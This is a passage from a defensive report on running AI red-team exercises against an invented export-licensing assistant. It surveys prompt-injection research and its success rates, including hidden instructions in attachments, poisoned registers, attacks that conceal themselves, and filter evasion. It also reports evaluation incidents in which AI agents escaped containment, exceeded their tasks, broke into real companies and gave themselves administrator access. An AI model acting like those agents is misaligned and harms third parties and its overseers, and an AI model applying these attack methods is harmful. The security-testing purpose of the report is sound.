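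There is little public sign that this has changed. The Department of Defense's *8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025) lists guidance for a "Red Team Specialist", but this is a cyber security role. The software guidance that MeriTalk describes is about AI tools for programmers, though it refers to a departmental guide on AI cyber risks. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, November 2026) reports a change to training that may produce more people able to attack AI systems but doesn't certify a team to do it. A certification scheme may exist out of public view. DARPA hopes that SABER, planned as a two-year programme, will produce a model process for AI red teams.

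Until there is a recognised certificate, a civil authority has to check a red team's AI skills itself. It can choose a vetted cyber team, check the machine-learning specialists' references, and ask them to attack a practice copy of the system before it signs the contract.

### Where to run the attack

The office can attack the live system, a copy that uses realistic data, or a closed cyber range, a purpose-built network with no outside connection.

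| Place | Realism | Danger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | Highest, with real staff, data and alarms | Can harm real applicants and records | Little to build, a lot to supervise |
| Copy with realistic data | High if the model and settings match, though officers may know it's a copy | Lower, but a badly isolated copy can still reach real systems | Moderate, mostly for writing believable cases |
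| Closed cyber range | Good for technical attacks, poor for office routine | Lowest, if the seal holds | High at first, lower when reused |

SC Media argues that ordinary security tests can often use isolated copies, but AI tests need the actual model or the live service because copying the settings doesn't reproduce a model's behaviour. That is a good reason not to substitute a smaller or older model. A copy that runs the same version avoids the problem, unless the vendor hosts the model, so the copy has to connect to its servers. Anthropic's rules for outside testers allow no outside connection except this one and require testers to keep the access keys outside the test environment.

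A sensible rule is to run each test in the most realistic environment where the control team could undo the worst result of a fully successful attack. In the invented office, a false application with a hidden instruction could go through the live queue if the control team can block the licence before it is sent out. Poisoned company records belong in a copy of the system, because the live assistant might use them to assess a real exporter before anyone removes them. AI agents that can attack computers should start in a closed range even if their task looks harmless, because the worst result may be unrelated to the task.

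The office therefore starts with the copy, and tries any AI agents in a closed range first. It can later send a harmless version of the attack through the live queue, with a block on the licence, to check whether officers behave differently on a copy.

### What a containment plan must cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when AI agents in the test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, blamed a similar incident on a misconfiguration by the firm Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* identifies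 OpenAI's incident at Irregular as separate from the one at Hugging Face.

Public bodies may also be victims. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a further disclosure in September. A red team that uses AI agents needs the same containment as the companies' tests, even though the companies were measuring what their models could do and a licensing office would be testing its own defences.

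Isolation failed in different ways. In Anthropic's cases, the internet connection was open by mistake, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked every route out. Anthropic later concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. OpenAI had tested its sealed environment, but the agents got past it through flaws that nobody knew about. A containment plan therefore needs a check before every run and further barriers in case the first one fails.

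When a test needs internet access, the plan also has to limit what an agent may do with that access, because isolation alone cannot prevent its misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model went beyond its task and took unauthorised actions online. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute found no resulting harm and no escape from its sandbox.

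Anthropic had set such limits poorly in its instructions. It told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and did not restrict where Claude could look for its target. In one test the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company in four runs. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list what is in and out of scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. That instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

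Agents may also look outside the test environment when they can't complete a task. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The control team should therefore check that every target is switched on and every task has a permitted solution.

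OpenAI had monitors that examined its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Anthropic wasn't watching its test logs in real time either. The control team can't count on a victim to raise the alarm. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

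A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity during a test on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen agents using the internet without permission a month earlier. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

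A thirty-minute delay may be too long. In one of Anthropic's incidents, malicious software that Claude had published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action and ends the task before a person investigates. Exercises should work the same way, since the office might lose only a morning's testing to a needless stop.

The office should also reset the environment between runs. Axios reports that another OpenAI model found security material left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access.

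All of these precautions are necessary even with a well-behaved model. Anthropic's newest model stopped after it worked out that its target was real, while an older one kept attacking, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. In September Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. An authority is even less able to predict how a vendor's model will behave, so its containment has to work when the model behaves badly.

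### The control team's checklist

Every member of the control team signs this list on the day of the first attack. The attack does not start until every answer is yes.

- The owner of every target has signed the rules of engagement, and the lawyer has checked that each had the power to do so.
- The AI vendors and other outside hosts have agreed in writing, or their systems are on the forbidden list.
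- Every tester has the right clearance and knows what to do with real personal data and classified findings.
- No real company, person or web domain shares a name with one in the scenario.
- Somebody tried today to get out of the test environment by every known route, and only the approved connections worked.
- The environment contains no real passwords or access keys, and nothing from an earlier run.
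- Each AI agent has written limits on its targets and actions, and somebody has confirmed that its task has a permitted solution.
- A monitor is checking the agents against those limits, and it blocked a deliberate breach this morning.
- A named person who can stop the exercise is on duty whenever the red team or its agents are working, and a rehearsal of the stop signal worked.
- The blue team knows whom to ask whether an alarm is real, at any hour.
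- The control team can block any test licence before it leaves the office, and staff have successfully restored the system from a backup.
- The control team has a contact list and a draft warning ready in case the attack reaches somebody else.

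## How a quarterly cycle is laid out

An authority that wants to run these exercises every three months will probably have to design the calendar itself. A brief search on 4 December 2026 found no government that publishes a standing quarterly programme in which a red team attacks its AI systems while a blue team defends them. Such a programme may exist in secret or in a document the search missed, but for now this report treats a quarterly cycle as a design choice rather than established practice.

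Some governments have tried parts of this approach. The US Air Force's DASH experiments are two-week events in which military crews use AI tools to help with command decisions. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* traces the series back to mid-2025, so the tests recur, but the article mentions no attacking team. According to Cooper (2024), in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*, the US, Britain and Australia held a one-off trial in late 2023 in which Australian scientists simulated electronic-warfare attacks on the three countries' robotic vehicles at a training area in South Australia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one-off public events, including one where participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice and a film guide reveal spoilers.

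MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, recommended in *AI Red Teaming* (2024) that independent teams attack high-risk AI systems before agencies buy them and again while agencies use them. A quarterly cycle is one way to follow that advice.

### DARPA's nine-month exercises

DARPA's SABER programme has the closest published design. DARPA wants its exercises, which it calls SABER-OpX, to be "more than just one-off verifications", as it put it in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA laid out the programme over 24 months:

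| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Planning and early development of attack tools |
| 5–13 | Exercise on a self-driving ground vehicle |
| 14–22 | Exercise on an autonomous drone |
| 23–24 | Final documents and a closing review |

Each nine-month exercise contains four experiments of about a week each, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1, the red team may use only existing tools and methods, to give a baseline. In the later experiments, it adds tools that contractors have built for the programme. DARPA designed the exercises this way to test the claim that a red team with the newest techniques can assess these systems better than a team without them.

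The red team tries to reduce the ground vehicle's average speed on the way to a destination and to make more of the drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail. It can use printed objects, electronic interference, computer intrusion or attacks on the model, but the attack has to work by affecting the AI. For example, the team may break into a computer to change what the vehicle perceives, but not to take over the steering directly.

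Three technical teams split the work. Contractors develop the attack tools and combine them into a kit. Existing research groups supply the vehicles and act as blue teams. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' help, and measures the results. Having military specialists use the tools makes sense, but it also means the attackers help measure their own results. The licensing office should keep its scorekeeper on the control team.

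A larger difference is what happens in the months between experiments. DARPA told bidders that making the blue teams' systems more robust was outside the programme, although the red team would share feedback. SABER therefore uses that time to build better attacks. A licensing office needs the time for repairs, because it has to keep using the system it has just attacked.

SABER also leaves out language models and all other generative AI. Its models interpret sensor data, for example to recognise an obstacle or a target. DARPA told one bidder that the effect on a human supervisor's decisions would count, but the main measures in its slides are the vehicle's speed and the drone's success rate.

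DARPA's baseline is the part most worth copying. The agency plans to run the ground vehicle in increasingly difficult conditions and score it by comparing its performance with and without an attack, so failures caused by hard terrain should not be counted as successful attacks. An office needs the same comparison because officers sometimes approve bad applications even when no one is attacking the system.

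### What has come of SABER so far

Several searches on 4 December 2026 found no published results from SABER. The programme started later than its first documents might suggest. Proposals were due by 6 May 2025, but DARPA dated its contract with BAE Systems, a defence company, 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts that contract at $3.9 million. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists another with Lockheed Martin, also from February, worth up to $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

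If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027. Three of its four experiments would have taken place by the end of November. This estimate is based on one contract date and the original schedule, which may have changed.

The lack of published results doesn't show that the exercises are late or have failed. Participants need Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. The findings may go straight to the programme's partners, which include the NSA, US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's operational test office, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Until some findings become public, other authorities can use SABER's calendar as a model but will have no evidence from SABER that it works.

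### How often to test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires threat-led tests much less often than quarterly. The financial firms that supervisors select must normally undergo one at least every three years, and the active attack must last at least twelve weeks. That gives the red team time to move slowly, wait for a useful mistake and try to stay hidden, as a state attacker would. But a bank could replace its AI model several times before the next test.

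Large cyber exercises often run once a year. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn organises one of them, Locked Shields, in which national blue teams defend the networks of a fictional country for a few days. The teams practise working together under pressure, but a licensing office can learn little about its own assistant from the exercise, because the teams are defending somebody else's network.

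MeriTalk's *GSA OIG’s English Calls for Continuous AI Risk Management Across Government* reports that Bill English, the chief AI officer at the US General Services Administration's inspector general's office, thinks annual assessments are still worth doing but are not enough for AI, because the systems change within weeks. He says an agency with no other security assessment is "in trouble".

Automated tests can keep up with such changes. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* (2026) describes a service from ASAPP, which sells AI for customer service. The company says it continuously attacks its own systems, looks for more than 50 types of weakness and tracks the attack success rate at each model update. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Even if they are accurate, an automated test cannot show whether a tired officer would notice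 a strange recommendation, because no officer takes part.

An update is a good reason to test outside the quarterly schedule. The office can rerun its old attacks whenever the vendor changes the model or its own staff change the instructions, the data sources or the screen that officers see. An attack that failed in March may work again in April because somebody shortened a summary.

| Timing | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
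|---|---|---|
| Every three years, with a long attack | Slow intrusions that nobody notices | Weaknesses that arrive with later updates |
| Every year, in a large joint exercise | Poor coordination under pressure | Weaknesses peculiar to one office's system |
| Every quarter | New attack routes and repairs that failed | An attacker who waits for months |
| At each new version | Old attacks that have started working again | Methods that nobody has written down |
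| Continuously, by machine | Sudden changes in the model's behaviour | Mistakes by officials |

A long secret test does not fit into a quarter, because a twelve-week attack would leave only one week to choose the scenario, get permission, build the test environment, repair the system and test it again. A four-week attack would fit, but it could not test whether the blue team would notice an intruder who takes one small action every two weeks.

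A programme needs both narrow exercises every quarter and a full-length exercise every few years. Each quarterly exercise can test one route into the system and check the repairs, while the full-length exercise imitates a patient attacker using all the routes together. Automated tests can run between exercises. An authority without enough staff for four exercises a year should run two complete ones, because four attacks without time for repairs would mostly produce a longer list of known weaknesses.

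### Thirteen weeks in the invented licensing office

The invented office's calendar has a condition for leaving each stage, so nobody can declare a stage finished just because the week is over.

| Weeks | Work | The office moves on when |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Scope and threat brief | Every system owner has signed, and the teams know the main attack route or have agreed not to know it |
| 3–4 | Attack preparation and baseline | The copy works, and the control team knows how the assistant and officers perform without a new attack |
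| 5–8 | Attack | The red team has obtained the licence and repeated the attack, or has run out of time |
| 9 | Joint replay | Both teams agree on what happened and when |
| 10–12 | Repair | Every weakness has a fix, a stopgap or a named official who accepts the risk |
| 13 | Retest and report | The head of licensing has the results, including any failed repairs |

In weeks 1 and 2, the control team updates the intelligence report on Country X. The office commissions a full report each year and asks only for changes each quarter, because a full quarterly report would take too long and would seldom contain anything new. The control team then picks one main route for the red team. It also records the exact version of the model, the assistant's instructions and the list of data sources, and asks the vendor to keep that version available until week 13.

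During weeks 3 and 4, the red team writes its false documents and web pages while the control team runs the baseline, a set of 40 invented applications. Twenty are ordinary, ten are unusual but lawful, and ten contain attacks that the office already knows about. At the normal fifteen minutes each, they take one officer ten hours. Two officers separately working through all 40 would need twenty hours in total, which the office can spread over the two weeks.

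The unusual applications reveal whether a defence works by refusing everything strange. If the office later blocks every attack but also turns away half of the lawful exporters, it needs to know that before calling the repair a success.

Officers who read the baseline cases will guess that an attack is coming. Over several quarters they may also learn that it usually comes in the second month. The control team can't keep the whole exercise secret, but it can hide the attack's route and starting day. It can also run its harmless tests of the live queue in weeks when officers don't expect an exercise.

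The red team starts week 5 with hidden-box access. If it makes no progress, the control team gives it a login in week 6 and some inside knowledge in week 7. The red team spends week 8 repeating the attacks that worked to see how often they succeed, because an attack discovered on the last afternoon may be real but can't be tested for reliability in time.

In week 5, the red team may find a serious weakness that also exists in the live assistant. Real applicants could exploit it while the exercise continues, so the control team must tell the system's owner immediately. The office adds a temporary safeguard to the live assistant the same day, such as sending every application with that kind of attachment to a specialist. It leaves the copy unchanged so that the red team can continue and the blue team has a fair chance to find the attack.

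The joint replay comes straight after the attack because people forget. An officer who has just approved the false application may remember what looked convincing about it, but a month later will probably reconstruct a reason from the file. The red team also still has its tools running in week 9, so it can show the defenders an attack instead of describing it.

Three weeks is enough time to change the assistant's instructions, restore a warning that the interface had cut off, or give officers a new rule for checking buyers, but it may not be enough for a vendor to change its model. On the first day of week 10, the blue team should therefore separate the repairs it can finish alone from those that need someone outside the office, and send the outside requests first.

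In week 13 the red team tries the old attack again, along with variants that the repairers have not seen. The report should go to the head of licensing even if the repair fails the retest. Such a failure is one of the most useful results of the quarter, because without the retest the office would have believed that the repair worked.

### What slips first

Permissions are likely to cause the first delay. A customs department may take a month to approve an attack on a copy of its database, and a vendor's lawyers may take longer. Hiring can also be slow. Nine months passed between SABER's deadline for proposals and BAE's contract, and at that pace an authority could not hire a red team within a quarter. The office should sign a contract and general rules of engagement that last at least a year, then use a short annex to set each quarter's targets and dates.

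The test environment often comes next. It needs believable records, a working model and only approved outside connections, and any of these can fail in week 4. When one does, there is pressure to start the attack anyway, which the control team should resist because a red team that spends its first week finding broken software learns nothing about the defenders.

The delays then build up in weeks 10 to 12. Managers tend to protect the attack stage because the red team costs money every day and its work is more interesting to watch than a change to a database. The report has a fixed date because a minister or a board expects it. Repair falls between the two, so a two-week delay leaves one week for it. Teams then postpone the retest and promise in the report to check the fixes later.

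If the exercise starts late, it's better to shorten the attack than the repair weeks. With a two-week delay, the red team attacks for two weeks and receives a login on the first day. The office will learn less about how an outsider gets in, but it will still find out whether an attacker with a login can obtain the licence, and it will have time to act on the result. A 2012 audit found poor follow-up after US military red-team tests, which is a good reason to protect the repair weeks first.

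Some repairs will still miss the deadline. In the example office, the vendor might need four months to stop its model from following hidden instructions. Meanwhile, the office can strip invisible text from attachments and refer first-time buyers of machine tools to a specialist. It records the weakness as open, names the official who has accepted the remaining risk, and schedules the retest for weeks 3 and 4 of a later quarter.

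The vendor may also withdraw the old version of the model halfway through. The control team should then rerun the 40 baseline cases on the new version before the attack continues. Otherwise, the office could mistake an improvement in the model for better work by the blue team, or blame the officers for a fault introduced by the update.

### A plan for four quarters

The office gives each quarter one main route, because trying all of Country X's routes in four weeks would leave little time to do any of them well. The target every quarter is an officer's approval of the licence.

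| Quarter | Main route | What the office wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application documents | Can careful wording or a hidden instruction get the machine tools approved? |
| 2 | Company records | Can false entries in registers and directories make a front company look reliable? |
| 3 | Stolen scoring rules | Can Country X rehearse in private until an application passes? |
| 4 | A flood of large attachments | Will officers approve the application when the assistant is too slow to use? |

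The order can change. If intelligence officers learn in January that Country X is buying small engineering firms, the company records should come first. The office should also be free to repeat a route when the repairs went badly, even if that delays the flood until the following year.

Rotating the attack route makes the quarters hard to compare. Suppose the red team obtains two licences in the first quarter and five in the second. The defences may have become worse, or false company records may work better than hidden instructions. To tell these explanations apart, the office has to keep part of the exercise the same, so it reuses the 40 baseline applications every quarter. If officers and the assistant do as well on these as before, the new route probably explains the extra licences, but if they do worse, something else has changed too.

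Officers may remember the fixed core of cases. One who has refused the same suspicious pump company three times will recognise it in the fourth quarter. The assistant won't, as long as nobody has trained it on the cases or stored them among its documents, so the control team can give it identical files each time and give the officers versions with new names, goods and quantities. The rewritten cases will never be exactly as difficult as the originals, so a small change in the officers' results is weaker evidence of a real change than the same shift in the assistant's.

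The repairers and the vendor should not see the core. If they do, they may fix those 40 applications and leave the underlying weakness in place. After each quarter, the control team can add one or two successful attacks to a separate list of old attacks, which the office runs against every new version. This list will grow, while the core stays the same size and remains comparable from year to year.

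Every third year, or sooner if the office changes its model or vendor, a full-length exercise replaces two quarterly ones. It lasts 26 weeks: six for preparation, twelve for the attack, one for the joint replay, six for repair and one for the retest and report. The red team uses all the routes together, and as few people as possible know that the exercise has started. Even in an exercise this long, the control team will have to supply the front company's history. Meanwhile, the office keeps running the old attacks automatically after each update.

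## What the attackers and defenders do during the exercise

In the first quarter, the invented licensing office's red team has four weeks to get an officer to approve six machine tools for Country X's front company. The attack passes through several stages, and the blue team can notice it at any of them if the office keeps the right logs. ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, is modelled on ATT&CK and also sorts techniques by stage, from reconnaissance to impact. Both teams can therefore use its terms in their write-ups.

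### One application, seen from both sides

The red team starts week 5 by reading documents available to any exporter, such as the licensing guidance, the office's job adverts and the tender for the assistant, which may name the vendor. It then files a few harmless applications, changing one detail each time, to learn which ones come back quickly and which take longer because a specialist is reviewing them.

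The blue team could hardly distinguish the red team's reading from ordinary visits in the web server's log. But the case-management log shows applications from three companies with no history, all asking about nearly identical pumps in one week. Each officer may see only one of these applications, so somebody has to compare cases across the whole office.

Next, the red team needs a way to influence what the assistant reads. The office's planners expect one of three:

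| Route | What the red team does | What the blue team could see | Which log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted document | Attaches a product sheet with a hidden instruction | Text that the software extracts but a person can't see on the page | Document processing |
| Compromised data supplier | Adds false entries to the imitation company register | Years of company history that all arrived in one update | Data imports |
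| Stolen staff account | Signs in as an officer and studies how the assistant scores cases | Sign-ins at odd hours, and searches for files that the officer isn't handling | Sign-ins and queries |

The attackers' main route this quarter is the planted document. The office invites strangers to send attachments, so the attackers don't need to break in and the firewall raises no alert. False register entries also arrive through an approved connection. Only the stolen account looks like an intrusion that security analysts are used to catching.

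If the attack works, the assistant gives the application a low risk score and drafts a recommendation to approve it. To investigate this later, the blue team needs a log of everything the model received and returned, and which version was running. An analyst can then rerun the case without the product sheet and see whether the score rises. If the office keeps only final scores, the analyst will see a low score for a company with a good record, just as they would for an honest exporter.

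The red team also has to conceal what it has done, since Country X fails if anyone reopens the file before the machines ship. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition that made concealment part of most of its 41 scenarios. In one, a planted email contained instructions for an AI assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would have no reason to think that a message was missing.

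The organisers checked separately whether the model had taken the harmful action and whether its reply revealed the attack. When the model took the harmful action, its reply did not reveal the attack about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the other replies probably contained clues that a careful reader could have caught, so officers have good reason to compare the assistant's summary with the application. In the office, the case-management log would show whether they had opened the application before approving it.

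### What the blue team has to do

The defenders first look for odd output. An officer might notice that the summary describes a high-precision milling machine as "workshop equipment". An automatic check might flag a score far below the usual score for such goods, or a document whose extracted text doesn't match the visible page.

The office could also buy a filter that looks for planted instructions, but it shouldn't rely on one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four such filters with an automated attack that adapted to each. It got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a stricter filter would also have blocked innocent documents. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

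Once somebody raises an alarm, the blue team traces the odd output to its source. The analyst reruns the case with one source removed at a time, first the product sheet, then the register entry, then the similar past cases. The same input can produce different scores, so the analyst runs each version several times. If removing the sheet restores a normal score, the sheet is probably the cause, but two sources can also cause the problem in combination, so the analyst may have to remove them in pairs.

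Researchers are trying to automate this work. *PI-Hunter* (2026) includes a simple method, used for comparison, in which one language model poses as a user and steers an AI agent towards sources that an attacker may have altered. A second model then reads the transcript, names the compromised sources and extracts the planted text.

The blue team then isolates the data. It keeps an exact copy of the product sheet as evidence, removes the sheet from the document store and the search index, and looks for the same text in other files. It also has to remove the approved application from the assistant's collection of past cases, or the assistant may later treat it as a precedent for trusting the same company. If the bad data came from a supplier, the office can go back to the last register update it trusts, but it will then lack current information about honest companies too.

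While this goes on, applications keep arriving. With the assistant, an officer who spends fifteen minutes on each low-risk case can clear 28 in a seven-hour day. If each case takes an hour without it, the officer can clear only seven. The office should decide before the exercise who can switch the assistant off, which applications come first and how long the others can wait. An attacker may want to force the office back to manual work, as Country X does with the flood of attachments in the fourth quarter, so officers need to practise deciding cases at the slower pace of working without the assistant.

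The last job is to check past decisions for damage, going back to when the attacker could first have altered the source, which may be months before the alarm. Suppose the log shows that the assistant used a false register entry in 60 cases, officers approved 41 of them, and nine shipments haven't left yet. Officers should start with those nine, which they can still stop. In an exercise, the control team can plant a few older bad decisions in the copy to see whether anyone looks for them.

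Google's red team keeps a detailed log of its actions. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) say in *How Google Does It* that the log helps defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. The two teams later compare the log with what the defenders detected and missed. Fabian and Rosenblatt also warn that attackers using AI can move so fast that sensitive information may be gone before the security team gets an alert. Country X could likewise steal the licensing office's scoring rules before the blue team got an alert. A wrongly approved licence is easier to recover from, because the blue team can still win by revoking it before the goods leave.

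### When the red team gets stuck

By the start of week 6, a specialist has refused all four of the red team's serious applications, and the red team doesn't know why. The control team can now consider giving it a leg-up. Under the ECB's *Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), testers qualify for one when they can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, even if the reason is a lack of time or resources. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines the term and sets the detailed rules for threat-led tests of financial firms.

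The teams should agree before the attack on a procedure for giving the attackers help, known as a leg-up. Otherwise, the control team may help too early because it wants to see the interesting attack it paid for, or too late because it is proud of the defences. The ECB's *Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) includes a section for this procedure in the plan. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a field guide by the security-testing firm mnemonic, says that TIBER-EU and the schemes based on it often don't explain when or how to give a leg-up. It recommends offering the smallest leg-up possible and documenting it rigorously.

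The office's calendar allows the red team a login in week 6, but the control team could first tell it only that a specialist had reviewed the applications. If that isn't enough, the login follows, and the scorekeeper makes an entry like this:

| Question | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who approved it, and when? | Head of licensing, Wednesday of week 6 |
| Where was the red team stuck? | Four refusals, and two days without progress after a hint |
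| What did it receive? | A login that shows the assistant's scores on the test copy |
| How could Country X have got this? | By buying or stealing a clerk's password, perhaps over several months |
| What can the result no longer show? | Whether an outsider could succeed, or whether the blue team would notice the theft of a password |

The ECB's guidance requires the red team's final report to list every leg-up and any blue team action that affected the test. Recording the blue team's actions matters when the defenders do well. If an analyst finds the hidden instruction on the third day, the control team should credit the detection and decide how to use the remaining weeks. It can give the red team a different route or let the two teams work together early. The ECB's *Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows limited joint work of this kind during the testing phase.

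### How AI systems hold up against persistent attackers

A red team will rewrite a document that fails and try again, so testing a system only against a fixed list of attacks can make it look much stronger than it is.

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much better attacks work when they are written for a specific model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for everyday work such as handling email and files. The best attack from a public test suite hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others, and the success rate rose to 81%. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including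 a bank. Trying each of five harmful tasks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

The model is two years old, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but the gap between ready-made and tailored attacks is a good reason to give a red team time to adapt. In its follow-up, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models. CAISI has also begun to use data from public competitions.

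Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI, held the first of these competitions for AI agents with the UK institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in outside data had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The paper calculates these rates per user session instead of per attempt, which is probably why both are higher than the roughly 3.4% of attempts that succeeded. The gap between the two rates matters most for a licensing office, because its applicants send documents and never chat with the assistant.

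Dziemian and colleagues analysed a follow-up competition held in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't show a fall from 27.1%, because the scenarios, the counting and the rule about concealment were all different.

Attackers kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so they had not run out of ideas. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The arena has continued since then, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),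 from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bug bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each. The original papers for most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks, but most of the 12 failed against the adapted attacks more than 90% of the time. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on its task. Fixed attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, and human participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers used a lot of computing power and sometimes saw a filter's confidence score, which an export applicant would never see.

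Some systems do resist these attacks. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to make one developer's email assistant reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails, and nobody got the secret in 6,000 attempts. That is encouraging, but leaking a password is obviously forbidden, whereas an attacker who tells the licence assistant to describe a machine as low risk is asking for something it does routinely.

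*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) is the published test closest to the licence example. It planted instructions in artificial specification and compliance documents. The average success rate was 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B (a small model that anyone can download), 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Four kinds of instruction worked on Claude Sonnet 5 no more than 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked more than 10.7% of the time. An authority choosing a model should therefore check the success rate for each kind of attack as well as the average.

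Most of these tests gave attackers a quick answer after every attempt, which the invented applicant does not get. Country X would wait days for each decision, and each attempt would need a company and an application. Even twenty attempts would stand out in the case-management log, so Country X would do better to practise in private.

### What AI agents change

AI agents make it much easier for attackers to practise in private. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while training those models to resist it. In one test, the attacking model practised on a simulation, then used what it had learned to attack a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

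OpenAI also recreated the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so a licensing office can't use it. OpenAI also reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But it trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would do against an attacker with different methods.

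The newest follow-up to the work on adaptive attacks comes from Google DeepMind and involves several of the same researchers. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in Gray Swan's arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They organized 16 agents into eight teams, which shared notes and a leaderboard of their best attempts. In each of 100 artificial scenarios, the agents had up to 320 tries to make a model take an action unrelated to its task.

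With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the strongest defender, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66% of scenarios, while the other six models resisted in 1 to 10%. When attackers were limited to 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models but resisted its own attacks in only 87% of scenarios. An authority that tests its assistant with last year's model may therefore miss attacks that a state with a newer model could carry out.

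Two differences limit how directly these figures apply to a working system. First, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models. In a separate test that kept those protections on, used a weaker attacker and allowed only 25 tries, their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. Second, the actions were mostly harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking, and a model might refuse something plainly dangerous. The second difference makes the test more relevant to the licensing office, where the planted instruction asks for an ordinary-looking recommendation.

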